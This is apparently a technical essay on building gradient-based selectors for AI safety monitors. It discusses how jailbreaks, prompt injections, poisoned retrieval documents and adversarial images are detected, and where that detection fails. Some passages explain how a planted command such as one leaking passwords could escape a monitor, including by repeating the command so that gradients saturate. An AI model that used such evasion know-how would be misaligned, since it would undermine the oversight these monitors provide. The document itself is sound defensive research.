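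The agreeing reply is a suitable target for jailbreaks, but a jailbreak usually combines a harmful request, which makes agreement less likely, with role play or other framing, which makes it more likely. The gradient norm can be large on either part. A reader trained to recognise harmful requests needs the request itself and may not flag a fragment of role play, so the builder should check which part the selector passes on.

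This target suits prompt injections less well. In the example, the user has asked for something harmless, so the model would agree with or without the planted command.

### Tracing a planted answer

When the attacker's goal is unknown, a monitor can choose its target in two steps. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* does this with the same gradient norm. Its system, TRACE, searches retrieved documents for an answer that an attacker has planted. It starts with a generic target, the log-probability of "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the five highest-scoring tokens in each of five retrieved documents, joins neighbouring tokens into phrases, and keeps any phrase that appears in at least four documents. Each remaining phrase then becomes a target. TRACE finds the three tokens in each document that most influence the model's probability of writing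 that phrase, and raises an alarm if any of them appears in at least three documents.

With these settings, TRACE flagged 88.13% of the poisoned cases and 13.16% of the clean ones, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. Rewording the generic target hardly changed the false-positive rate, which stayed between 13.16% and 13.64% across four versions. All four versions lead up to an answer, though, so this is little evidence of how TRACE would perform with a different kind of target.

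TRACE looks for tokens that drive the answer, but its target doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. On 17 questions for which several clean documents supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate was 39.22%. A better gradient formula wouldn't remove this error. A correct answer repeated in five documents can influence the model in much the same way as a false one, so the monitor's reader has to tell them apart.

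TRACE also ignores punctuation. Without this filter, its false-positive rate rose to 73.14%, because punctuation marks often appeared among the most influential tokens. The filter is probably right for a reader that receives fragments of text, but for a probe or a verbalizer it could discard good evidence, because a punctuation mark can be an evidence position.

### When both replies begin with the same token

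The probability of the reply's first token takes the least compute to differentiate, because the model doesn't have to generate the rest of the reply. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies a condition under which this target fails. The paper studies images that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a vision-language model gives a reply the attacker chose. The model converts an image into a sequence of embeddings and processes them alongside the word embeddings. The proposed defence, Gradient Token Masking, scores the image embeddings, replaces the highest-scoring 5% with zeros and lets the model answer.

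Masking can work with such a small budget because these attacks are concentrated in a few narrow stretches of embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues blanked out one short stretch at a time, they found that blanking most stretches had no effect on the attack, but blanking a few narrow ones largely disabled it.

The difficulty arises when the attacker's reply and the model's ordinary reply begin with the same token, for example "I". Zhang and colleagues call this token alignment. Let $\tau$ be the shared first token, $e_j$ the $j$-th image embedding and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the model assigns to $\tau$. Their theorem states that

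$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau \mid \text{altered image}) = \nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau \mid \text{clean image}) + O(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how far the attack has moved the embeddings. The gradient on the attacked image is thus nearly the same as the gradient on a clean one.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- On the clean image, the model is almost certain that the first token is $\tau$.
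- The attacker's reply also begins with $\tau$.
- The attack moves the embeddings only a little.
- The log-probability is smooth near the clean image, with bounded second derivatives.

Smoothness and the small move are enough for the equation, because a function with bounded second derivatives can't change its slope much over a short distance. Near-certainty makes matters worse by shrinking the gradient itself. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

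$$\nabla \log \pi(\tau) = \nabla z_\tau - \sum_v \pi(v)\, \nabla z_v.$$

When $\pi(\tau)$ is close to 1, the sum is almost equal to $\nabla z_\tau$, so the two terms nearly cancel, which is a form of saturation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining gradient mostly reflects the model's general tendency to begin with $\tau$ and carries negligible information about the attack. This goes a little further than the theorem, which limits the absolute difference between two gradients. A selector uses only the order of the positions, and if the clean gradient is close to zero, a small term due to the attack could still change that order. The theorem is a good reason to distrust the ranking under token alignment, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is useless.

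The theorem also does not apply directly to text, because a planted sentence adds whole tokens to the input, which is not a small change in the embeddings. However, the underlying condition is common in text. The assistant in the example may begin with "Here" whether it goes on to summarise the page or leak the passwords. In that case, the first token gives the selector no basis for ranking the planted command above other text.

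### The length of a hidden state

To get around token alignment, Gradient Token Masking uses a target from inside the model. Let $h_1$ be the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token. The score is

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2,$$

which measures how strongly each image embedding can lengthen or shorten $h_1$. The hope is that $h_1$ already contains information about the rest of the reply that the first token's probability doesn't reveal. This target also requires no guess about what the attacker wants the model to write.

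Zhang and colleagues prove that, up to small errors, this score ranks the embeddings in the same order as the gradient of the attacker's whole reply. The proof also assumes that the attack succeeds and that the later tokens depend on the image mainly through $h_1$, and nearly linearly for small changes. Finally, it assumes that the direction in which $h_1$ affects the probability of those tokens is roughly parallel to $h_1$.

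The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which is hard to accept. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and in a space of that size two unrelated directions are almost at right angles. If the important direction is at right angles to $h_1$, a token can change the rest of the reply completely without changing the length of $h_1$. The dependence on $h_1$ is doubtful too, because later positions in a standard transformer attend to what the lower layers have computed, not to the last-layer hidden state.

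The experiment is more informative than the proof. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded after masking:

| Target used to choose what to mask | First tokens differ | First tokens match |
|---|---|---|
| First-token output | 0.91% | 30.91% |
| Length of the hidden state | 0.91% | 24.55% |

Both targets stop nearly every attack when the first tokens differ, but do far worse when the tokens match. The hidden-state target then recovers only about a fifth of the loss. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 110 images, in which case the targets would differ by seven images. That is some evidence for the hidden-state target, but far too little to treat token alignment as solved.

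A more direct remedy is to extend the target past the shared opening to the tokens where the harmful and ordinary replies diverge. This adds little computation if the reply is known, but the monitor must either guess the harmful reply or wait until the model has written one.

### When the model ignores the planted instruction

Waiting for the real reply also has a drawback, because the model may not have done what the attacker wanted. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *PromptLocate* when they tried to find the injected text in contaminated documents. They split each document into segments and scored each segment by its effect on the likelihood of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's actual reply. They used three scoring methods, none of which used gradients. One kept only the segment being scored, another removed it, and the third, based on Shapley values, averaged its effect over many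 combinations of segments.

Jia and colleagues measured word overlap between the segments each method picked and the true injected text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attribution methods scored between 0.21 and 0.63 on six of the seven attacks, and between 0.68 and 0.78 on the seventh, an optimised attack called NeuralExec. PromptLocate, which uses a detector trained on fragments of injected instructions, scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on all seven attacks.

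Jia and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. They found it hard to choose a threshold that separated injected segments from clean ones, and the scores were less informative when the model did not carry out the injected instruction. An injection can disrupt the user's task without being obeyed, for example if the assistant neither summarises the page nor sends the passwords.

The threshold problem matters less for a selector, because it passes on a fixed number of positions. The disobedience problem remains, though the figures only partly support it. NeuralExec and another attack, Combined, both averaged a score of 0.50 on the attacker's task, yet the attribution methods reached an overlap of only 0.40 to 0.48 on Combined. Something besides obedience must affect how well attribution works. Overlap is a stricter test than a monitor needs, because it rewards finding all of the injected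 text, while a selector needs to pass on only one evidence position.

Still, the reasoning applies to gradients. If the assistant ignores the planted command and writes a good summary, the gradient of that summary will mostly point to the parts of the page that the summary covers. An operator would usually want to know about the failed attack too, since the attacker can try again with different wording.

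A hypothetical target avoids this dependence on the model's behaviour. The monitor can compute the gradient of the log-probability of a data-sending tool call even when the model made no such call. The gradient need not vanish, because an improbable reply doesn't cause the cancellation that a near-certain one does. But the builder must list the dangerous actions in advance and run a backward pass for each. If five actions share one forward pass over a transcript of 1,000 positions, this takes about 6,000 token-passes, nearly as many as the 6,500 needed to verbalize 50 positions.

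### The reader's own score

Differentiating the score that decides the verdict, instead of the model's reply, achieves nothing if that score comes from a linear probe. Such a probe computes $w \cdot h_i + b$ from the hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$, where $w$ is its list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $w$ at every position, so the gradient norm gives every position the same score. Gradient times input gives $w \cdot h_i$, which is the probe's output without the constant, so it ranks positions exactly as the probe does.

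With a verbalizer the difficulty is different, because a position gets a score only after the reading that the selector was meant to avoid.

The idea is more useful when a probe reads one position in a later layer and the selector scores many positions in an earlier one. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* does something close to this with Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research found that chat models represent the decision to refuse along a single direction in their hidden states. The project measures how far the hidden state at the last prompt position in layer 15 extends along that direction, much as a linear probe would, then computes the gradient of this number with respect to hidden states in layer 5. The method could work with any earlier layer and any position.

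The project compared these gradients with the directions of known features, each roughly corresponding to one concept. For the prompt "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the feature most aligned with the gradient concerned sexual content. Adding that feature to the hidden states made the model refuse, although it had answered the prompt without this change. Similar experiments worked on the other two prompts, one about bacteria and one about payment. All three prompts were written by hand to lie near the border between answering and refusing, so the results may not hold for ordinary traffic.

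In the hugging example, the gradient shows which change to the hidden states would push the model towards refusal. It doesn't show that sexual content was already present, so a selector that scores positions by gradient norm can still give a high score to a position with an innocent word.

### Scoring words or scoring hidden states

Token Highlighter, TRACE and Gradient Token Masking all take gradients with respect to the input embeddings, so their scores indicate which input tokens influence the target. A probe at layer $L$ reads hidden states instead. Because attention moves information between positions, the best position for the probe may not be that of the most influential token.

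A model with two positions and one number per position is enough to show the difference. Position 1 holds a harmful word with embedding $e_1 = 1$, and position 2 holds a full stop with embedding $e_2 = 0$. By layer $L$, attention has copied the word's information to the full stop:

$$h_1 = e_1 = 1, \qquad h_2 = e_1 + e_2 = 1.$$

Later layers use only the full stop, so the target output is $F = h_2$. Gradient times input gives these scores:

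| Where the selector takes the gradient | Position 1 (word) | Position 2 (full stop) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden states at layer $L$ | 0 | 1 |

With a budget of one position, the selector passes the word if it uses embeddings and the full stop if it uses layer $L$. A probe would succeed at either position in this toy model, but it may not in a real transcript. Neither "send" nor "passwords" is suspicious alone, so a probe may be able to recognise the command only from the position where attention combines them. A selector for a probe at layer $L$ should therefore take its gradients with respect to the hidden states at layer $L$. This also saves some computation, because the backward pass doesn't have to continue to the embeddings.

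*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) sets out attribution by layer and position in more detail. Its experiments add a concept, such as "bread", directly to the hidden states of Gemma-3-27B and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Let $s$ be the strength of the injection, $F$ the target output and $A_{ltf}$ the activity of feature $f$ at layer $l$ and position $t$. Each feature then gets the score

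$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ltf}} \cdot \frac{\partial A_{ltf}}{\partial s}.$$

The first factor measures how strongly the feature influences the output, and the second measures how strongly it responds to the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that ranking features by each factor gives two sets that only partly overlap. Some features respond to the concept, but later layers filter out their effect, and others influence the output without responding to the concept.

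A monitor needs to read hidden states that respond to the threat. An ordinary gradient selector measures only how much each state influences the output. It can't measure how much the state responds to the threat, because no one can differentiate with respect to the strength of an unknown attack.

The same work explains why scores from different layers shouldn't be ranked together. All the influence of the injection passes through the hidden states of any single later layer, so the scores at that layer, summed over its positions and features, account for the whole effect apart from a small reconstruction error. The next layer's scores account for the same effect again. If the reader uses two layers, the selector should rank each layer's positions separately.

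Matching the layers is of limited use near the top of the model because, in the last layer, only the positions from which the model predicts reply tokens affect the reply. Every earlier position has a gradient of exactly zero there, even if a probe could easily detect the attack from its hidden state. A layer-matched selector is therefore more suitable for probes in the early or middle layers. How much it improves on embedding gradients is still an open question. The heatmaps in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* sum scores over positions to compare layers. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* also sums over positions, and lists this as a limitation because it may hide the contribution of individual tokens.

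### Turning a gradient into one score

The formula that reduces the slopes at a position to one score can reverse the ranking. Take two tokens whose embeddings have only two numbers:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient norm | **5** | 1.41 |
| Signed sum of products (gradient times input) | −1 | **2** |
| Absolute value of the signed sum | 1 | **2** |
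| Sum of the positive products only | **3** | 2 |

With a budget of one token, the norm and the positive products select token A, and the other two scores select token B. Token A's slopes are steep, but their effects have opposite signs and mostly cancel when summed. Which token the reader should see can't be determined from the scores alone, because it depends on what each token stands for.

The sign used to rank positions has to match the target output. If the target is an agreeing reply, a harmful request will tend to have a negative signed sum, because it makes agreement less likely. A selector that sorts from highest to lowest would then put the request near the bottom and select polite phrases instead. If the target is refusal, the same request should have a positive sum and rise to the top. Keeping only the positive products only partly fixes the problem, because a token whose products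 are all negative gets a score of zero.

The choice of score should also fit what happens to the selected tokens. Token Highlighter ranks by the norm but then shrinks embeddings, and the two steps don't quite match. Multiplying the embedding $x_i$ by $\beta$ changes the target by approximately

$$-(1 - \beta)\, \nabla_{x_i} F \cdot x_i,$$

which depends on the signed sum. With $\beta = 0.5$, shrinking token B lowers the log-probability of agreement by about 1, whereas shrinking token A, the one the norm selects, raises it by about 0.5. The estimate is rough, since halving an embedding is a large change and slopes describe small ones. It does mean that success at weakening attacks is indirect evidence about a ranking. A monitor leaves the tokens as they are and needs to know only whether a reader can recognise the threat from them.

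For a first version, the norm is the safer choice because it can't discard a position just for having the wrong sign, but it uses part of the budget on positions where only a different word would have mattered. The absolute signed sum avoids some of that waste but misses tokens like A. One backward pass produces both scores, so the builder can split the budget between them with almost no extra compute and compare the mixture's selector recall with that of each score alone.

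## Finding and correcting gradient saturation

Neither the gradient norm nor the signed sum can rank a position properly if the slopes there are close to zero. In a language model, this happens in two ways. Output saturation arises in the last step, where the model turns logits into probabilities. For a single target token, it shrinks the scores of all positions by the same factor. Internal saturation arises in the layers before that step and shrinks the scores of only some positions, so it can push the evidence out of the top $k$.

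### When the model is almost certain of its reply

As in the case of token alignment, near-certainty about a reply token $y$ shrinks the gradient of its log-probability. To see by how much, start from the same formula, with $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p(v)$ for its probability:

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p(v)\, \nabla z_v.$$

Now take the term for $y$ out of the sum, and write $q(v) = p(v)/(1 - p(y))$ for the probability of $v$ given that the token isn't $y$:

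$$\nabla \log p(y) = \big(1 - p(y)\big)\Big[\nabla z_y - \sum_{v \neq y} q(v)\, \nabla z_v\Big].$$

The bracket compares the logit of $y$ with a weighted average of the other logits. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.1 when $p(y) = 0.9$ and 0.001 when $p(y) = 0.999$, so a small gain in certainty makes every gradient a hundred times smaller.

Suppose the bracket has length 2 at a planted command. The gradient norm there is 0.2 when the model is fairly sure of its reply and 0.002 when it is very sure. A selector that passes every position scoring above 0.05 would find the command in the first case and miss it in the second. Pooling positions from many transcripts and reading the highest-scoring ones has the same problem, because it favors transcripts where the model was undecided.

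Taking the top $k$ within one transcript avoids the problem, since all 400 positions share the factor. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to show that ranking tokens by their influence on the model's confidence is equivalent to ranking them by their influence on its entropy, if the relative sizes of the logits stay fixed. Rounding can still cause errors, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds 0.999 to 1. Software that stores $p(y)$ this way computes $1 - p(y)$ as 0 and loses the term for the reply token, so the softmax should run in 32-bit precision.

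The protection also fails for targets longer than one token. The log-probability of a whole reply is a sum over its tokens, and each token has its own factor. Suppose the target is "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and a jailbreak has raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.999 while the model gives "I'd" only 0.6, so the factors are 0.001 and 0.4. The ranking then mostly reflects what makes the model write "I'd" after "Sure", which has little to do with the attack, and this problem gets worse as the jailbreak becomes more effective.

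Differentiating a logit difference removes the factor. If $r$ is a rival token, such as the first token of a refusal, then

$$F = z_y - z_r = \log p(y) - \log p(r), \qquad \nabla F = \nabla z_y - \nabla z_r.$$

If there is no obvious rival, the builder can use the log-odds $\log \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$, because its gradient is exactly the bracketed term above. For a longer target, the builder can sum the log-odds of the tokens where the harmful and ordinary replies differ.

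A single raw logit is less suitable, because a token that raises every logit equally doesn't change any probability. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend scoring logits instead of probabilities, but they correct for this by subtracting the average contribution to all the classes.

### When two phrases hide each other

Choosing a better target doesn't help with internal saturation. In the toy model $f = \min(1, a + b) + 0.1c$, with every input at 1, the first term stays at its maximum when $a$ or $b$ changes slightly.

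| | $a$ (harmful) | $b$ (harmful) | $c$ (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fall in $f$ when this input alone is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a budget of one position, the selector passes the harmless word to the monitor. Removing one phrase at a time doesn't reveal the phrases' effect either, because the remaining phrase keeps the first term at 1. Removing both lowers $f$ from 1.1 to 0.1, ten times the effect of removing $c$. In a real transcript, hundreds of harmless positions would have small nonzero slopes, and a budget of 20 might include neither phrase. An attacker might be able to cause this saturation by stating the command twice.

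*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) gives an example from an early LSTM language model. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave the next word "than" a probability of 0.53, so output saturation can't have been severe. "More" is the word that most obviously calls for "than", but its gradient score was −0.0009, while "claimed" scored 0.0054, so a one-word selector would have passed "claimed" to the monitor. Integrated gradients gave "more" 0.66 and "claimed" 0.19. This is one hand-picked sentence, but it shows that internal saturation can change which word ranks first.

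### Where transformers saturate

Activation functions are the simplest case of saturation. ReLU has a slope of zero for every negative input, and GELU and SiLU flatten when the input is strongly negative. If a planted phrase switches off a unit that would have contributed to a refusal, the phrase matters a great deal, but almost no gradient passes back through that unit. Attention can saturate similarly when it is concentrated on one position.

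Redundant evidence causes trouble even when attention is spread out. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, prove this for the raw attention scores $a_j$, which the model converts by a softmax into attention weights $s_j$. If $g_j$ is the slope of the target output with respect to the weight on position $j$, then

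$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Suppose two copies of a command each receive half the attention and carry the same information. Then $g_j = g_k$ and the gradient is zero, because any attention added to one copy is taken from the other. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cut-offs they chose to make the cases countable. They also found that removing the two largest attention scores together in Llama-3.2 1B consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

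A duplicated command may not disappear as completely as it does in the toy model, because its tokens also influence the target through the content that attention copies from them. That part of the gradient doesn't cancel, and when attention is split evenly between two copies, each copy keeps about half of it.

Normalisation is easier to overlook. Before each attention or feed-forward step, most current models divide the hidden state by its root mean square $r$, an operation called RMSNorm. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) derives its matrix of slopes:

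$$J = \frac{1}{r}\, D \left( I - \frac{x x^\top}{d\, r^2} \right),$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $d$ is the number of entries in it and $D$ holds learned weights. The factor $1/r$ means that a hidden state ten times as large passes back a tenth of the gradient, so the gradient norm is biased against positions with large hidden states.

The bracket has a worse effect on gradient times input. Since $x^\top x$ is almost exactly $d r^2$, multiplying $J$ by $x$ gives almost zero, as expected when rescaling $x$ doesn't change the normalised result. At the input to the last layer, every earlier position can affect the reply only through this normalisation, so gradient times input scores all of them close to zero, however much the model relies on them. In lower layers the cancellation is only partial, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the unnormalised state is also passed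 upwards. A selector that takes gradients at upper-layer hidden states should use the gradient norm or one of the modified backward passes described below.

### Scaling the embeddings to look for saturation

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the first version of DeepLIFT, warned that a zero local gradient can give misleading importance scores. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper illustrated this with the network on which the toy model is based. Saturation isn't always present, so it is worth testing for it before applying a correction. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found integrated gradients no better than gradient times input, and took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon there.

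Sundararajan and colleagues introduced a simple test for saturation, which involves multiplying all the input values by a number $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and plotting the target output and the gradients. They ran it on an image classifier with thirty random images. The output flattened for all of them, in most cases by $\alpha = 0.2$. The scores before the softmax flattened too, so a logit target can't fix internal saturation. For the LSTM, they scaled the embeddings of ten-word passages. Nearly all of the 20 curves started close to zero, varied in the middle and were flat near $\alpha = 1$.

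In the toy model, the scaled output is $\min(1, 2\alpha) + 0.1\alpha$. The three gradients are 1, 1 and 0.1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0, 0 and 0.1 beyond it. The ranking reverses where the curve bends, so the pattern to look for is a target output that has levelled off, together with top positions at $\alpha = 1$ that differ from those at lower $\alpha$. A convenient number to record is the share of the top $k$ positions at full input that are also in the top $k$ at, say, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$.

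Current language models make the plot harder to interpret. *CWM* (2026) points out that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, RMSNorm cancels any scaling of the embeddings. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the first layer still receives the full text, and only the unnormalised state that bypasses it has shrunk. A flat curve may therefore mean that the scaling has removed very little. The cancellation fails near zero because RMSNorm includes a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) shows that for tiny inputs the operation becomes linear, with a slope of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the learned weights. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is about 316. The gradients there can be very large, so the test needs closely spaced values of $\alpha$ near zero.

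Liu and colleagues ran the test on LLaMA-3.2, with a passage in which the word "Columbia" leads the model to predict "liberal". Around $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, regardless of what those tokens were. At intermediate values, function words such as "and" often ranked first. "Columbia" ranked highly only near full input. The rankings disagreed, as they would under saturation, but here the plain gradient at full input gave the sensible ranking.

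A mismatch therefore can't tell the builder which ranking to trust. On test transcripts where the threat's location is known, removing it can:

| Target output when every copy of the threat is removed | Threat's rank at full input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a lot | High | The gradient works on this transcript |
| Changes a lot | Low | Internal saturation |
| Hardly changes | Low | The target output has little to do with the threat |
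| Hardly changes | High | The model is sensitive there, but the actual words contribute little |

If removing all the copies has a large effect but removing one has almost none, redundancy is the cause. Repeating the test with a logit difference instead of a log-probability shows how much of the flattening came from the output.

### Changing the backward pass

DeepLIFT runs the network on the real input and on a reference input. At each activation function, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input between the two runs. With a reference of all zeros, the sum $a + b$ in the toy model rises from 0 to 2 while the capped term rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5. Each harmful phrase scores 0.5 and the harmless word scores 0.1, so a selector with a budget of one passes a harmful phrase. The scores add up to 1.1, the whole change in $f$.

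This basic version, called the Rescale rule, can mislead when two phrases are harmful only in combination. If the output is $\min(a, b)$, the rule assigns all the credit to whichever input is smaller. A second rule, RevealCancel, averages over the orders in which positive and negative contributions could be added and assigns each phrase half the credit, but it can also assign credit to noise. Neither rule specifies how to divide credit when two quantities that both depend on the text are multiplied, as happens throughout attention, so people who apply DeepLIFT to a transformer have to decide this themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues also show that DeepLIFT's scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

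Newer methods were designed for attention. AttnLRP passes shares of the output backwards through the layers and splits the credit at each multiplication. GIM, the method that Edin and colleagues propose, makes three changes to the ordinary backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights out so that redundant positions no longer cancel so neatly.
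- It treats the size used in normalisation as a constant, so the cancellation in $J$ disappears.
- It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that both depend on the text are multiplied, because ordinary gradients count the text twice there.

Edin and colleagues compared these methods on seven language models and six datasets. The dataset closest to safety monitoring is HateXplain, in which the model decides whether a post contains hate speech. The scores below measure how far the output falls, on average, as blank tokens replace more and more of the top-ranked tokens, so higher scores are better.

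| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| AttnLRP | not available | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| GIM | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

AttnLRP and GIM did well on every model they could run on, whereas integrated gradients was excellent on Gemma but useless on the smaller Qwen. DeepLIFT was often no better than gradient times input. The comparison probably overstates GIM's performance a little, because GIM's formula uses the same blank token as the test, and Edin and colleagues chose its temperature using Gemma-2 2B on this dataset and one other.

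The improvement seems to come more from correcting double counting, which isn't a form of saturation, than from correcting redundancy in attention. When Edin and colleagues left out the temperature change, which addresses redundancy, the HateXplain score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 on Qwen-2.5 3B, hardly moved on Llama-3.2 1B, and rose from 0.80 to 0.85 on Qwen-2.5 1.5B. Leaving out the halving, which addresses double counting, lowered the two Qwen scores to 0.15 and 0.17.

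GIM is the first correction to try for a selector because it takes about as much compute as one ordinary gradient. However, the test above measures influence on the model's answer, so a builder would still have to check that GIM's ranking improves the selector's recall.

### Averaging gradients over other inputs

Path methods such as integrated gradients also use gradients from the region where a saturated model's output still changes with the input. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this reduces the effect of saturation but makes the result depend on the baseline and the path.

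Integrated gradients has clearly outperformed other gradient methods on some language-model tasks but not all. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks internal components, such as attention heads, by how well the top-ranked ones reproduce the model's behaviour. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while gradient times input scored 0.14 on all four. These identical low scores suggest that gradient times input broke down completely, possibly because of saturation. On four grammar tasks, the two methods almost tied. *GrAInS* (2025), which selects the top $k$ tokens to steer a model, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

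Liu and colleagues got the opposite result when they deleted the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. Integrated gradients clearly beat gradient times input in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset. It did much worse on Gemma-3 1B, scoring 0.69 against 1.56 on one dataset.

They used only 20 steps, which may be part of the explanation. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that scores took about 500 steps to settle for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and it used 1,000 for Qwen. With that many steps, integrated gradients takes much more compute than verbalizing the whole transcript, so running a path method to convergence is useful only as an occasional check on a faster selector.

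SmoothGrad averages the gradients of $n$ copies of the input, each with random noise added:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averaged gradients over noisy copies of an input to address a different problem from saturation, gradients that fluctuate sharply between inputs that look the same. They judged the results by eye on images and recommended about 50 copies, with noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range.

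Noise of that size rarely moves the toy model out of its flat region. With $\sigma = 0.2$ on each input, $a + b$ falls below 1 in only about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so each harmful phrase gets an average gradient of about 0.0002, far below the harmless word's 0.1. The phrases overtake it only when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.55, at which point the noise nearly obscures the input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs and contribute additional noise. This is a serious problem for text, because a noisy embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token. SmoothGrad is better suited to a selector whose top $k$ changes with trivial rewording, but even there, 50 copies take 100,000 token-passes for 1,000 positions.

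### Removing groups of tokens

Of the manipulations of the toy model's text, only removing both phrases revealed them, but the positions to remove together usually aren't known in advance. A transcript of 400 positions has 79,800 pairs, and testing each pair would take a separate forward pass. Removing whole sentences reduces the number of candidates, but if two sentences contain the same command, removing one may have little effect while the other remains. Grouping sentences with similar wording and removing each group at once would handle repeated commands, but not two commands that are worded differently.

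Random removal doesn't require grouping the segments. It deletes each segment with a probability of one half, runs the model, and repeats this many times. A segment's score is the average target output when it is present minus the average when it is absent. In the toy model, $a$ makes a difference of 1 whenever $b$ is missing, which is half the time, so the expected scores are 0.5 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0.1 for the harmless word. The method works less well the more often a command is repeated. With five copies, one copy matters only if the other four are gone, so its score drops to about 0.06, below that of the harmless word. Deleting a larger share of the text helps, but it makes the inputs less like the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about deleting pixels, since the output may fall simply because the input has become unusual.

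Running a hundred random versions of a 1,000-position transcript, each about half the original length, takes about 50,000 token-passes. That is too much compute for routine traffic if a single modified backward pass works nearly as well, but it is feasible for a few hundred test transcripts, including some where the tester has deliberately repeated the planted command.

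## Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gets around saturation by using gradients at inputs between a baseline and the real text. But an unsuitable baseline can hide a planted command as thoroughly as saturation does.

### From a baseline to a score

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. In the steps below, $x$ is the real input and $x'$ is the baseline. The baseline is not called $b$ because $b$ is the name of a phrase in the toy model.

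1. Choose a baseline with one embedding for every position in the real input.
2. Move from the baseline to the real input along a straight line, in $m$ equal steps. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the input is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, so the embeddings at all positions change together.
3. Compute the gradient of the target output at each step, add up the gradients and divide by $m$.
4. At each position, multiply every average slope by the difference between the real embedding and the baseline embedding, then add up the products.

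With enough steps, the scores $s_i$ satisfy a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i s_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

A tiny move along the line changes the output by the sum of the slope in each direction times the distance moved in that direction. Adding up these changes gives the total change in output. The same is true of any part of the line, so the scores mostly come from the parts where the output changes most.

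Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the positions. Sundararajan and colleagues show that other smooth paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. They prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two variables that have equal values and can be swapped without changing the model's output. Two copies of a command in a transcript don't quite meet that condition, since in most chat models the later copy can attend to the earlier one but not the reverse.

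### One toy model, two baselines

In the toy model $f(a, b, c) = \min(1, a + b) + 0.1c$, plain gradients at the real input $(1, 1, 1)$ are zero for both harmful phrases, $a$ and $b$.

| Baseline | $a$ (harmful) | $b$ (harmful) | $c$ (harmless) | Sum of scores | Change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 − 1 = 0.1 |

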